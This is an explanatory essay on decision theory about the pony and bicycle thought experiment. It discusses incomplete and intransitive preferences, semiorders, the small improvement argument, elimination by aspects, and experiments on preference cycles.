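# The pony and bicycle example of intransitive preference

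## The example and where it comes from

The pony and bicycle example is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they should choose. It is at least an apparent counterexample to the assumption that a person's preferences rank all options from worst to best, with ties allowed.

A child can have either a pony or a bicycle as a present and cannot choose between them. Someone then adds a bell to the bicycle. The child likes the bell and would choose a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, without hesitation, but still cannot choose between the bicycle and the pony.

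The child's preferences are not strange, but they make the three presents difficult to rank. If the child valued the pony and the plain bicycle exactly equally, any improvement to the bicycle, however small, should make the child prefer it to the pony. The bell is an improvement, yet the child still doesn't prefer the bicycle with the bell to the pony.

### The three judgements

Write P for the pony, B for the plain bicycle and B⁺ for the bell bicycle, which differs from the plain one only in having a bell. The symbol ≻ stands for strict preference: x ≻ y means that the agent ranks x above y. The symbol ∼ stands for no preference: x ∼ y means that neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x. The child's judgements are then:

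- B⁺ ≻ B
- P ∼ B
- P ∼ B⁺

The story is usually associated with the American decision theorist Peter Fishburn, and the symbol ∼ follows his usage. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) took strict preference as basic and defined ∼ as its absence. He called ∼ "indifference" and applied it to a person who sees no real difference in value between two options, is unsure which is better, or finds them impossible to compare. It is safer to keep the word "indifference" for someone who judges two options equally good, and to say "no preference" when the reason is unknown, as it is for the child in the story.

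The child may have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options, the child neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most formal work on preference assumes that preferences are complete, although incomplete preferences are common in everyday life. For example, someone choosing among five objects who knows that she likes the first one best does not need to rank the other four.

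Transitivity is the rule that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Suppose the child is indifferent in the strict sense, and judges the pony exactly as good as each bicycle. Then the plain bicycle is at least as good as the pony, and the pony is at least as good as the bell bicycle, so by transitivity the plain bicycle is at least as good as the bell bicycle. But the child strictly prefers the bell bicycle, so we must reject either one of the judgements or transitivity. If the child's preferences are instead incomplete, neither "at least as good" premise is true, so no contradiction follows.

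Fishburn's textbook contains a different condition, which the child violates whatever the reason for the hesitation. Under this condition, if x ≻ y, then for any third option z, either x ≻ z or z ≻ y. If x is the bicycle with a bell, y is the plain bicycle and z is the pony, the child must prefer the bell bicycle to the pony or the pony to the plain bicycle, but does neither. Fishburn thought the condition open to criticism because it assumes people have "a rather uncanny power of preferential judgment". The criticism is understandable, since a child who prefers the bicycle with a bell would have to rank every other option, however unrelated, below that bicycle or above the plain one.

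The condition matters because Fishburn proved that it guarantees a utility function when the options can be numbered in a list and the agent never prefers both x to y and y to x. A utility function u assigns one number to each option so that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). No such function exists for the child. Because the child has no preference between the pony and either bicycle, u(P) would have to equal both u(B) and u(B⁺), but because the child prefers the bicycle with the bell, u(B⁺) would also have to be greater than u(B).

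Fishburn showed that a weaker numerical representation is still possible if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and the agent never prefers an option to itself. We can give each option a number so that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred one has the higher number. For the child, the plain bicycle could get 1, the bell bicycle 2 and the pony any number. But nobody can tell from these numbers which pairs the child is undecided about.

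The child's preferences are an example of what Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, called nontransitive indifference, in which an agent has no preference between a and b or between b and c, yet strictly prefers a to c. They do not form a cycle, in which the agent strictly prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A cycle requires at least three strict preferences, and the child has only one. Fishburn described nontransitive indifference as the most innocuous failure of transitivity. He discussed cycles under a separate heading and was also willing to defend some of them.

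An attribute is one respect in which a person compares options, such as companionship or usefulness for transport. One option dominates another if it is better in some attribute and worse in none. The bell bicycle dominates the plain one, which makes that comparison easy. When the pony is compared with either bicycle, neither dominates the other, because a pony is better company but a bicycle is easier to leave outside a school.

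### Who told it first

Neither the attribution to Fishburn nor the original wording is confirmed, and the story above is the commonly told version, not a quotation. Its most likely source is a survey of nontransitive preferences that Fishburn published in 1991, but this is also unconfirmed. He had already reviewed the narrower subject of intransitive indifference in *Intransitive Indifference in Preference Theory* (1970), an *Operations Research* article that covers consumer choice, probability and social choice.

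A version in which the better bicycle has a speedometer instead of a bell may go back to Leonard Savage, the statistician who built one of the standard theories of choice under uncertainty, supposedly through a handbook chapter on preference and utility that R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes published in 1965. This attribution is no firmer than the rival one, but it would explain how the story reached Fishburn, who named Savage as one of his two great teachers in the subject and cited the Luce and Suppes chapter in his 1988 book.

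The label "Fishburn's example" is not much help in tracing the pony and bicycle story, because it refers to more than one example. In *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for instance, the "Fishburn example" of intransitive preference is about a person thinking of changing jobs.

### Cases of the same form in Fishburn's books

Fishburn may or may not have told the story of the pony, but he used its structure. In his 1970 textbook, he asks the reader to imagine a funding decision in which about $1,000 seems the best allocation, and amounts become less preferred the further they are from it in either direction. The reader prefers $955 to $950 because it is closer to the ideal, but may have no sure preference between $950 and $1,080, or between $955 and $1,080. Here $955 corresponds to the bicycle with a bell, $950 to the plain bicycle and $1,080 to the pony. The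 extra $5 makes $955 better than $950, but it doesn't settle whether it is worse to give about $50 too little or about $80 too much.

A gamble in the 1988 book is perhaps the closest match to the pony example. The gamble offers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, and most people cannot say to the dollar what sure sum would be just as good. Fishburn imagined someone who has no preference between the gamble and $367, or between the gamble and $366. That person still prefers $367 to $366 without having to think about it.

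The same book has a version with improvements on both sides. A member of a planning board thinks $200,000 is the right budget for a new playground. The member prefers $191,000 to $190,000 and $205,000 to $206,000, because in each case the first figure is closer to the ideal. But the member has no preference between $191,000 and $206,000, or between $190,000 and $205,000. Adding a saddle gives the pony example the same structure. The child prefers the pony with a saddle to the pony without one, and the bicycle with a bell to the bicycle without one, but cannot choose between the pony with a saddle and the bicycle without a bell, or between the bicycle with a bell and the pony without a saddle.

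### Armstrong's bread and cheese

Economists were arguing about intransitive indifference well before Fishburn. The most persistent advocate was Wallace Edwin Armstrong, an English economist who had started out as an anthropologist and studied psychology in his last year as a Cambridge student. Aggio (2025), in *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha*, a history of this line of work, traces the argument to an article Armstrong published in 1939. In it, Armstrong attacked the theory of consumer choice that John Hicks and Roy Allen had proposed a few years before, which sorted combinations of goods into sets so that a consumer was indifferent between any two combinations in the same set.

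Armstrong's example was a series of combinations of bread and cheese, each made from the one before by swapping a little cheese for a little bread. The consumer has no preference between neighboring combinations. After enough swaps, though, the consumer does have a preference between the latest combination and the first, because differences too slight to notice individually have added up.

The explanation came from experimental psychology. People can tell a bright patch of colour from a dim one, but if an experimenter makes the two similar enough in brightness, people can no longer see the difference, even though it still exists. Aggio links Armstrong's argument to Weber's law, according to which the smallest change in a weight that a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the original weight. Armstrong thought preference worked in a similar way. In 1950 he attributed intransitive indifference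 to "the imperfect powers of discrimination of the human mind", and added that no other explanation seemed to work.

In 1936, before Armstrong, the Romanian mathematician and economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had explored a psychological threshold, and Armstrong later apologised for having missed his work. In 1956 Luce formalised the idea as the semiorder and gave a better example than bread and cheese: a person who likes coffee without sugar can't taste the difference one grain of sugar makes, but can tell a sweet cup from a plain one.

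This fits the pony example poorly. In the bread and cheese series, the small differences go unnoticed and the large one is obvious. The child immediately notices and values the bell, which is a small difference, but cannot decide between the pony and the bicycle, which are very different.

The story can be made to fit Armstrong's account, but the result is odd. Suppose each present has a definite value to the child, who notices a difference in value only when it exceeds some threshold. The bell's value must exceed the threshold, because the child prefers the bicycle that has one. The pony's value must be within the threshold of both bicycles' values, because the child has no preference between the pony and either bicycle. The pony must therefore be worth more than the plain bicycle but less than the one with a bell. A second improvement of the same size, such as a lamp, would then make the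 child choose the bicycle over the pony. That might happen, but nothing in the story suggests it would.

A fixed threshold fails altogether when there are improvements on both sides. The board member prefers $191,000 to $190,000 and $205,000 to $206,000, so each pair must differ in value by more than the threshold, and the two differences must add up to more than twice the threshold. That sum also equals the value of $191,000 minus that of $206,000, plus the value of $205,000 minus that of $190,000. At least one of these two differences must therefore exceed the threshold, and the member would notice it, but the member notices neither. The same argument applies to the child with the saddle and the bell.

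Fishburn nonetheless quoted Armstrong's phrase about imperfect discrimination directly after the case of $950, $955 and $1,080, as though it covered that case too. The phrase fits the case only loosely, because the reader can easily tell $950 from $955.

A defender of Armstrong could answer that the threshold is lower for two bicycles than for a bicycle and a pony, because people judge the relative value of similar things more finely than that of dissimilar ones. This is reasonable, but it gives up Armstrong's claim that a difference in value becomes recognisable once it is large enough. On the amended account, a person can miss a large difference between dissimilar things but notice a tiny one between similar things, and the explanation now depends on how the options resemble each other, attribute by attribute.

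## What the child's lack of preference means

No utility function can fit the child's three judgements if having no preference means equal utility. Either the child is indifferent between the pony and each bicycle, in which case indifference is not transitive, or the pony is unranked against at least one of the bicycles. Many philosophers have used cases like this one to argue that some pairs of options are unranked.

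### The small improvement argument

The philosopher Ruth Chang named their reasoning the small improvement argument. Applied to the child's presents, it runs as follows:

1. The child prefers neither the pony nor the plain bicycle to the other.
2. The child prefers the bell bicycle to the plain one.
3. The child does not prefer the bell bicycle to the pony.
4. If the child were indifferent between the plain bicycle and the pony, the child would prefer the bell bicycle to the pony.
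5. So the child is not indifferent between the plain bicycle and the pony, and the two are unranked.

The fourth step relies on a part of transitivity called PI-transitivity (P for preference, I for indifference). Under PI-transitivity, someone who prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z also prefers x to z.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, and Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In 1974 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa described a woman who prefers $1,500 to $1,000 but has no preference between her virtue and either sum. He concluded that her virtue and the money were incomparable. Joseph Raz later made the same argument about value instead of preference, using careers in law and music as his example.

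A similar argument can be made against transitivity. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (2023), keeps the first three steps but assumes that preferences are complete. The child must then be indifferent between the plain bicycle and the pony, and PI-transitivity fails. The story gives no reason to keep transitivity and drop completeness rather than the reverse. Anyone who keeps both must deny that a fully rational child would make these judgements. Raleigh attributes a view of this kind to Donald Regan, who thought a rational person in such a case should only admit to being uncertain how the options compare.

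The choice between incompleteness and intransitivity therefore depends on other arguments. Money pumps are the usual argument for transitivity. Raleigh also mentions that some philosophers argue that the grammar of comparison makes preferences complete, while John Broome argues that it supports transitivity but not completeness. Economic theorists have built models of incomplete preferences and models of intransitive ones. People may not fit either, since *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together.

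### How much transitivity the argument needs

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out exactly what one must assume to conclude that preferences are incomplete. For the child there are only four possibilities, because each of the two comparisons with the pony is either a case of indifference or an unranked pair.

| Pony and plain bicycle | Pony and bell bicycle | Complete? | Transitive? | Suzumura consistent? |
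|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Indifferent | Yes | No | No |
| Indifferent | Unranked | No | No | Yes |
| Unranked | Indifferent | No | No | Yes |
| Unranked | Unranked | No | Yes | Yes |

PI-transitivity rules out the first two rows, which implies that the pony and the plain bicycle are unranked. The mirror-image condition is that someone who is indifferent between x and y and prefers y to z must prefer x to z. It rules out the first and third rows, which implies that the pony and the bell bicycle are unranked. If we assume only that indifference is transitive, we rule out just the first row. The child's preferences must then be incomplete, but we can't tell whether the pony is unranked against the plain bicycle, the bell bicycle or both.

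Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, is weaker than full transitivity. It requires that if a chain of "at least as good as" judgements leads from x to y, the agent does not strictly prefer y to x. Only the first row breaks this rule, through the same chain that breaks transitivity, from plain bicycle to pony to bell bicycle. Van Hees and colleagues proved that in any case of this type, some pair is unranked exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

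They also proved that the judgements alone can never establish incompleteness. An observer who knows only what the child prefers cannot rule out the first row, which has only one strict preference and so no cycle. In that row the child has a best choice in the usual sense, because the pony and the bell bicycle are each at least as good as everything else. In the last row no present is at least as good as both of the others, but the child can still avoid choosing one that is worse than another.

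### Explanations of the hesitation

Fishburn's three sources of "indifference" were real equality, uncertainty about one's own preference, and incomparability. Equality is the hardest to defend here because it requires something like Armstrong's imperfect discrimination to explain why indifference is not transitive, but the child easily notices the bell.

Uncertainty is a more natural explanation, especially for a child who has never owned a pony. On this view the child does rank the pony above, below or level with each bicycle, but doesn't know which. A week with each might settle it. But there would have to be an exact point at which one more accessory changed the ranking, even if nobody could find it. Chang finds such precision hard to believe when people compare very different careers, and it isn't much easier to believe about ponies and bicycles.

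**Incompleteness.** If the pair is unranked, there is no such point to find, and it isn't odd that adding the bell doesn't settle the choice. *Matching with Incomplete Preferences* (2022) describes indifference as a "knife edge", meaning that a small improvement to either option should create a preference. The child still hesitates after the improvement, which is the best reason for thinking the child isn't indifferent. However, the paper acknowledges that choices alone cannot distinguish an unranked pair from intransitive indifference.

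The most serious objection comes from gambles. Suppose a third present, a rabbit and a scooter, offers slightly less companionship and slightly less transport than the average of the pony and the bicycle, and the child cannot rank it against either. If the child judges gambles by their average companionship and average transport, a coin toss between the pony and the bicycle is better than the rabbit and scooter, because it offers more of both. But the toss can only give the child the pony or the bicycle, and the child prefers neither to the rabbit and scooter, so it is strange to prefer the toss.

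This violates a rule called Negative Dominance, under which a person who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over options with several attributes conflict with the rule, given some plausible assumptions about gambles. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses the rule, along with assumptions linking the value of lives to the value of outcomes, to argue that any two lives are comparable in their value for whoever lives them. A defender of incomplete preferences can reject Negative Dominance or the averaging. I doubt that either can be rejected without some drawback, since both look reasonable until they are combined.

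**Vagueness.** John Broome argues, in a collection that Andersson and Herlitz edited in 2022, that cases like this are only cases of vagueness. A word like "bald" has borderline cases, and we could make it precise in many ways by choosing different numbers of hairs as the cutoff. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Suppose "better" works like this for the child. On every precise version, the bell bicycle is better than the plain one. On some versions the pony is better than both bicycles, and on others it is worse than both. So it is indefinite whether the bell bicycle is better than the pony, and the third step of the small improvement argument is not definitely true.

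This view is attractive because it draws on something everyone already accepts, that comparisons can be vague. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017) that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases without a further gap in the ranking. Broome adds that the view accounts for gradual change. As the bicycle gains a bell, then a lamp, then a basket, it comes closer to being definitely better than the pony. If all these bicycles were simply unranked against the pony, the additions would not change how they compared with it.

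Broome used to rely on a stronger argument, the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if x is definitely not better than y, but y is not definitely not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. Luke Elson gave a counterexample about holidays, in which he prefers large countries to countries that are not large and cares about nothing else. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so the principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. But that could be true only if France were definitely large, which it is not. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions.

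Chang's main objection, in the same Andersson and Herlitz collection, is that we can settle a vague case by decree but not a hard comparison. If we declare a borderline man bald, there is nothing left to find out, but a teacher who arbitrarily declares one of two very different finger paintings more beautiful has not settled whether it is. The objection is stronger for beauty than for the child's preferences, because a child who decides to want the pony may come to prefer it.

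**Parity.** Chang holds that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. On this view, the small improvement argument would show that the pony and the bicycle are not equal, but not that they are incomparable.

Chang supports this with a chain of small steps. The chain starts with a bicycle so rusty that the pony is clearly better, and a series of small improvements turns it into the plain bicycle. The rusty bicycle is comparable with the pony, and Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. The plain bicycle must therefore be comparable with the pony too. Since it is neither better nor worse than the pony, and the two are not equally good, they are on a par.

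The reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that if "comparable" is vague, Chang's chain is most plausibly a paradox of this kind. If "comparable" is precise, there may be a sharp point at which comparability ends, and ruling this out in advance begs the question. This is a good reason to doubt the chain, but parity could exist even if the chain fails to prove it.

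### Why thresholds fail

The explanations disagree about what "no preference" means, but we can compare the child's strict preferences with different kinds of ordering without deciding between them. Fishburn's 1970 textbook sets out two conditions, p10 and p11, that Luce had introduced into preference theory:

- p10: if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
- p11: if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then for any d, a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

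A semiorder satisfies both conditions, and nothing in it is preferred to itself. For a finite number of options, a semiorder is equivalent to one utility scale with one fixed threshold, where the agent prefers x to y exactly when x's utility exceeds y's by more than the threshold.

The original three presents form a semiorder. For example, the plain bicycle could have a value of 0, the pony 0.6 and the bell bicycle 1.2, with a preference threshold of 1. The bicycles differ by 1.2, so the child prefers the one with the bell. The pony differs from each bicycle by only 0.6, so the child has no preference between the pony and either bicycle. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with the general result that a threshold on a single scale can produce this pattern.

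Suppose a fourth present is a bicycle with a bell and a lamp, B⁺⁺. The child prefers it to the bell bicycle but still has no preference between it and the pony. Since B⁺⁺ ≻ B⁺ and B⁺ ≻ B, the semiorder condition p11 requires B⁺⁺ ≻ P or P ≻ B. The child has neither preference, so the four presents do not form a semiorder. Armstrong's fixed threshold cannot account for these preferences for the same reason.

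An interval order needs to satisfy only p10 and, again, the condition that nothing is preferred to itself. The threshold can vary from one option to another. Each option gets an interval on the utility scale instead of a point, and the agent prefers x to y only when x's interval lies entirely above y's. Fishburn described the length of the interval as a kind of vagueness. We can give the plain bicycle the interval from 0 to 1, the bell bicycle 2 to 3, and the bicycle with both accessories 4 to 5. The pony gets 0 to 5, which overlaps all three. These intervals plausibly describe a child who knows roughly what a bicycle is worth but has little idea about ponies.

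p10 fails if the child prefers a saddled pony, P⁺, to the plain pony but has no preference between the saddled pony and any bicycle. Since P⁺ ≻ P and B⁺ ≻ B, p10 requires P⁺ ≻ B or B⁺ ≻ P, and again neither is true. Lengthening the intervals does not solve the problem. The saddled pony's interval must begin no higher than the plain bicycle's ends, because those two overlap. The plain bicycle's interval ends below the start of the bell bicycle's, which begins no higher than the plain pony's ends. The saddled pony's interval therefore begins below the end of the plain pony's, so the child could not prefer the saddled pony to the plain one.

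Fishburn thought both conditions reasonable when options have one natural order and preference only rises or only falls along it. He warned that they may fail in this way when several factors influence preference.

### Ranking by dominance

Suppose the child compares the presents only by companionship and usefulness for transport, and prefers one to another only when it dominates the other. The scores below are invented, but they reproduce every judgement so far.

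| Present | Companionship | Transport | Preferred to |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pony | 9 | 3 | None |
| Pony with saddle | 9 | 4 | Pony |
| Bicycle | 1 | 7 | None |
| Bell bicycle | 1 | 8 | Bicycle |
| Bicycle with bell and lamp | 1 | 9 | Bicycle, bell bicycle |

The child has a strict preference in four of the ten possible pairs. Each of the other six contains a pony and a bicycle, with the pony better as company and the bicycle better as transport. Strict preference here is transitive, because if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x is at least as good as z in both attributes and better in at least one. Nothing dominates itself, so the ranking is a strict partial order, which doesn't have to satisfy p10 or p11.

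Dominance is a very cautious rule. Under it, no improvement in transport alone could make the child prefer a bicycle to the pony, whereas most defenders of incomplete preferences think that a large enough improvement often would. A less cautious child could consider a range of weights for the two attributes and prefer one present to another only if the first has the higher weighted total at every weight in the range. If companionship has from 25 to 50 percent of the weight, the same six pairs stay unranked, but the child would prefer an electric bicycle with 1 for companionship and 12 for transport to the plain pony.

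Utilities are still of some use in representing preferences like these. Fishburn proved in his Theorem 2.5 that the weaker numerical representation exists for any strict partial order whose options can be numbered in a list. It can also give two options the same number if, for every third option, the agent either has a preference between it and each of the two or has no preference between it and either of them. The proof uses the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn's result that any strict partial order can be extended to a full ranking without reversing any strict preference.

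Adding the two scores for each of the five presents gives one such function, with values of 12 for the pony, 13 for the pony with the saddle, and 8, 9 and 10 for the three bicycles. The transport scores alone give another, with values of 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9 in the same order. Both functions respect all four strict preferences, but the first ranks both ponies above every bicycle and the second ranks them below. Someone who saw only one list would think that the child preferred one kind of present to the other.

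Ten full rankings without ties are consistent with the child's four preferences, and they disagree on exactly the pairs the child leaves unranked. On the incompleteness view, the child has only the preferences that all ten rankings share. A defender of the vagueness view could treat each ranking as one way of making "better" precise, and would get the same four definite preferences.

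## How comparing by attributes produces intransitive choice

A child with no preference between the pony and the bicycle may still have to take one. If someone offered the same pair again and again, the child might take the pony on some days and the bicycle on others. Psychologists describe such behavior with choice probabilities. Write p(x, y) for the probability that the child takes x when the choice is between x and y. Many models assume that this depends only on the difference in utility:

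p(x, y) = F(u(x) − u(y))

Here F rises with the difference and equals one half when the difference is zero. Tversky wrote in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that the two most developed probabilistic models of the time both had this form.

Suppose the odds are even between the pony and each bicycle. Then all three presents have the same utility, so the child should choose the plain bicycle over the same bicycle with a bell half the time, which is absurd. Slightly uneven odds don't help much. If the child chooses the plain bicycle over the pony 50 percent of the time and the bell bicycle over the pony 51 percent of the time, the formula implies that the child will choose the bell bicycle over the plain one only 51 percent of the time.

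### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky published elimination by aspects, a theory that avoids this result. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) describes the procedure. The chooser ignores any aspect that all the options share, picks one of the remaining aspects with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats these steps until one option is left.

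For illustration, suppose being a pony and being a bicycle each have a weight of 10, and having a bell has a weight of 0.1. These numbers are invented, but any small weight for the bell gives much the same result.

| Choice | Aspects that differ | Probability of taking the first |
|---|---|---:|
| Plain bicycle or pony | Bicycle 10; pony 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Bell bicycle or pony | Bicycle 10, bell 0.1; pony 10 | 10.1/20.1 ≈ 0.502 |
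| Bell bicycle or plain bicycle | Bell 0.1 | 0.1/0.1 = 1 |

The bell hardly affects the choice between a bicycle and the pony because it is a tiny part of what distinguishes them. It is the only difference between the two bicycles, so it decides that choice every time. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* contain the same calculation for holidays. Paris and Rome each have a weight of 1,000. A trip to Paris with an extra dollar always beats Paris alone, but it beats Rome with probability 1001/2001.

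The theory also makes a sensible prediction when all three presents are available. The child takes the pony with probability 10/20.1 and otherwise the bell bicycle, never the plain one. Kohli and Jedidi discuss a similar case from the economist Gerard Debreu, in which a shop offers one Debussy record and two equally good recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. If equally attractive records had equal chances, each would have a one-third chance, so adding the second Beethoven recording would make the customer less likely to buy the Debussy. Under elimination by aspects, adding it mostly reduces the chance that the customer buys the other Beethoven recording.

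It is less clear that the theory reproduces the child's lack of preference. In 1969 Tversky defined preference as choosing one option more than half the time. By that definition, the child narrowly prefers the bell bicycle to the pony, and the puzzle about transitivity disappears. Keeping the original three judgements requires a stricter definition, such as choosing an option at least 75 percent of the time. Accessories would then need a weight of 20, twice that of the bicycle itself, before the child preferred the bicycle to the pony. Tversky also thought that a person's state of mind at each moment fully determines the choice, and that the probabilities reflect changes from one moment to the next. This differs from the child having no ranking at all.

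We can rewrite the probabilities in the table as follows:

p(x, y) = ½ + ½ × (w(x) − w(y)) / d(x, y)

Here w is an option's total weight, and d is the total weight of the aspects that only one of the two options has. The bell adds 0.1 to the difference in total weight in both comparisons, but we divide that 0.1 by 20.1 when the other present is the pony and by 0.1 when it is the plain bicycle. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a general family of such models, in which a difference in utility has less effect when the options are less alike. This is close to the amendment a defender of Armstrong could make, that people judge similar things more finely than dissimilar ones.

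The formula also shows that elimination by aspects never produces a cycle in choices between two options. One option is chosen over another more than half the time exactly when its total weight is greater. So if A is chosen over B more often than not, and B over C, then A is also chosen over C more often than not.

### When attribute comparisons form a cycle

A cycle needs a rule under which the advantages in separate comparisons do not add up consistently. Fishburn (1991), in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, surveyed models that allow this. In his additive nontransitive model, an agent prefers x to y exactly when

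φ₁(x₁, y₁) + φ₂(x₂, y₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ, yₙ) > 0

Each term compares the two options on one attribute, and is positive if the comparison favors x and negative if it favors y. Swapping the options changes only the sign, so φᵢ(a, b) = −φᵢ(b, a), and an attribute on which the options are equal contributes zero. If every term is an ordinary difference in utility, the sum is the total utility of x minus that of y, and preferences are transitive.

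Tversky had studied a narrower version, the additive difference model, in which the agent applies an increasing function to the difference in utility on each attribute. The function may give large differences disproportionately more or less weight. He proved that with three or more attributes, preferences are transitive only if all these functions are straight lines. With two attributes, the functions may curve, but they must have the same shape apart from scale. Transitivity is therefore a demanding condition for anyone who compares options this way, even if they use all the information about every attribute.

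Fishburn's model can represent the child's three judgements by scoring +1 for each attribute in which x is better than y and −1 for each in which it is worse. With companionship and transport as the only attributes, this is the same as ranking by dominance, and the scores sum to zero whenever the child compares the pony with a bicycle.

The three presents cannot form a cycle in this model, provided that improving an attribute never counts against an option. There are only two possible directions for a cycle:

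1. **Plain bicycle ≻ bell bicycle ≻ pony ≻ plain bicycle.** The two bicycles differ only in the attribute that the bell improves, so every other term in their comparison is zero. For the child to prefer the plain bicycle, the improvement would have to count against the bell bicycle, which we have ruled out.
2. **Bell bicycle ≻ plain bicycle ≻ pony ≻ bell bicycle.** If the child prefers the plain bicycle to the pony, the sum for that comparison is positive. Replacing the plain bicycle with the bell bicycle changes one term, and cannot lower it. The sum is still positive, so the child prefers the bell bicycle to the pony, which contradicts the last step of the cycle.

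The same argument applies to any three options in which one dominates another. A cycle of three therefore requires each option to have some advantage over both of the others.

Three attributes are enough to produce one. Suppose three options have these scores, and the agent prefers whichever option is better in more attributes:

| Option | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
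| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on attributes 1 and 3, B beats C on attributes 1 and 2, and C beats A on attributes 2 and 3. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each option's scores add up to 6, so someone who added them would have no preference between any two. The cycle arises because the majority rule counts advantages regardless of their size. For example, A is better than B by one point on two attributes, while B is better by two points on the other.

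### Can a cycle be reasonable?

In *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, LaValle and Fishburn (1988) argued that intelligent people have good reasons for cyclic preferences in so many situations that a theory of rational choice should not exclude these preferences.

When preferences form a cycle, no option is at least as good as all the others, but LaValle and Fishburn pointed out that an agent who can choose at random may still have a best choice. Suppose a lottery gives A, B or C with equal chances, and the agent compares it with A by averaging the three possible comparisons. A ties with itself, B loses to A, and C beats A by the same margin, so the average is zero. The average against B or C is also zero, so the agent prefers none of the three options to the lottery.

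An agent can choose from all the options at once, or choose a smaller group first and then an option within it. These procedures give the same result when preferences are transitive, but can give radically different results when they are intransitive. LaValle and Fishburn conceded that this counts in favor of transitivity.

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives a more persuasive example of a reasonable cycle. A fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. The portfolios' earnings are independent. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. A broker who wants the reward should therefore choose A over B, B over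 C, and C over A.

One could reply that this describes the options badly. The broker wants the reward, and choosing A gives a 2/3 chance of it when the rival has B but only a 4/9 chance when the rival has C. If we treat these as different options, the broker always prefers the higher chance and there is no cycle. I think this reply succeeds here, because the rival's portfolio changes what the broker gets. It works less well for someone who prefers whichever present is better on most attributes, since a present is the same object whatever else was available. We could still count "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" as different options, but if we always allow that, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity.

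The other common reply is that cycles are mistakes. Fishburn noted in a 1991 survey that many researchers attribute them to faulty experiments, careless choices, poor judgement or unexamined biases. Tversky's interviews give this view some support. Most of his subjects who chose in cycles believed their preferences were transitive, and one, on seeing the record, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained a rule that would produce those choices, the same person called it reasonable. People may endorse both transitivity and a way of comparing options that conflicts with it, without noticing the conflict.

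### Experiments on cycles

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Their rankings on intelligence, looks and wealth match the scores of A, B and C above. Seventeen students chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and none chose the reverse cycle. Random guessing would produce about as many cycles, but split between the two directions. Each student compared each pair only once, so the study could not show whether any of them would choose the same way again.

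Tversky therefore repeated every choice. He offered people gambles with prizes of $5.00, $4.75, $4.50, $4.25 and $4.00, with the chance of winning rising from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc instead of numbers, expecting people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize, but to notice large differences and choose the better chance. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It resembles Armstrong's threshold, except that the threshold applies to one attribute, and a second attribute decides when the difference in the first is below the threshold.

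After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky selected eight who had seemed to choose this way. Each then faced every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles 75 to 85 percent of the time, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 percent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. For five, the violation was statistically significant.

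In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of the students and designed new applicant profiles to suit each person's apparent threshold. About 31 percent of the triples were intransitive, compared with the 20 percent expected under weak stochastic transitivity. Because he chose both the people and the options to produce cycles, his results show that cycles can occur but give little evidence of how common they are.

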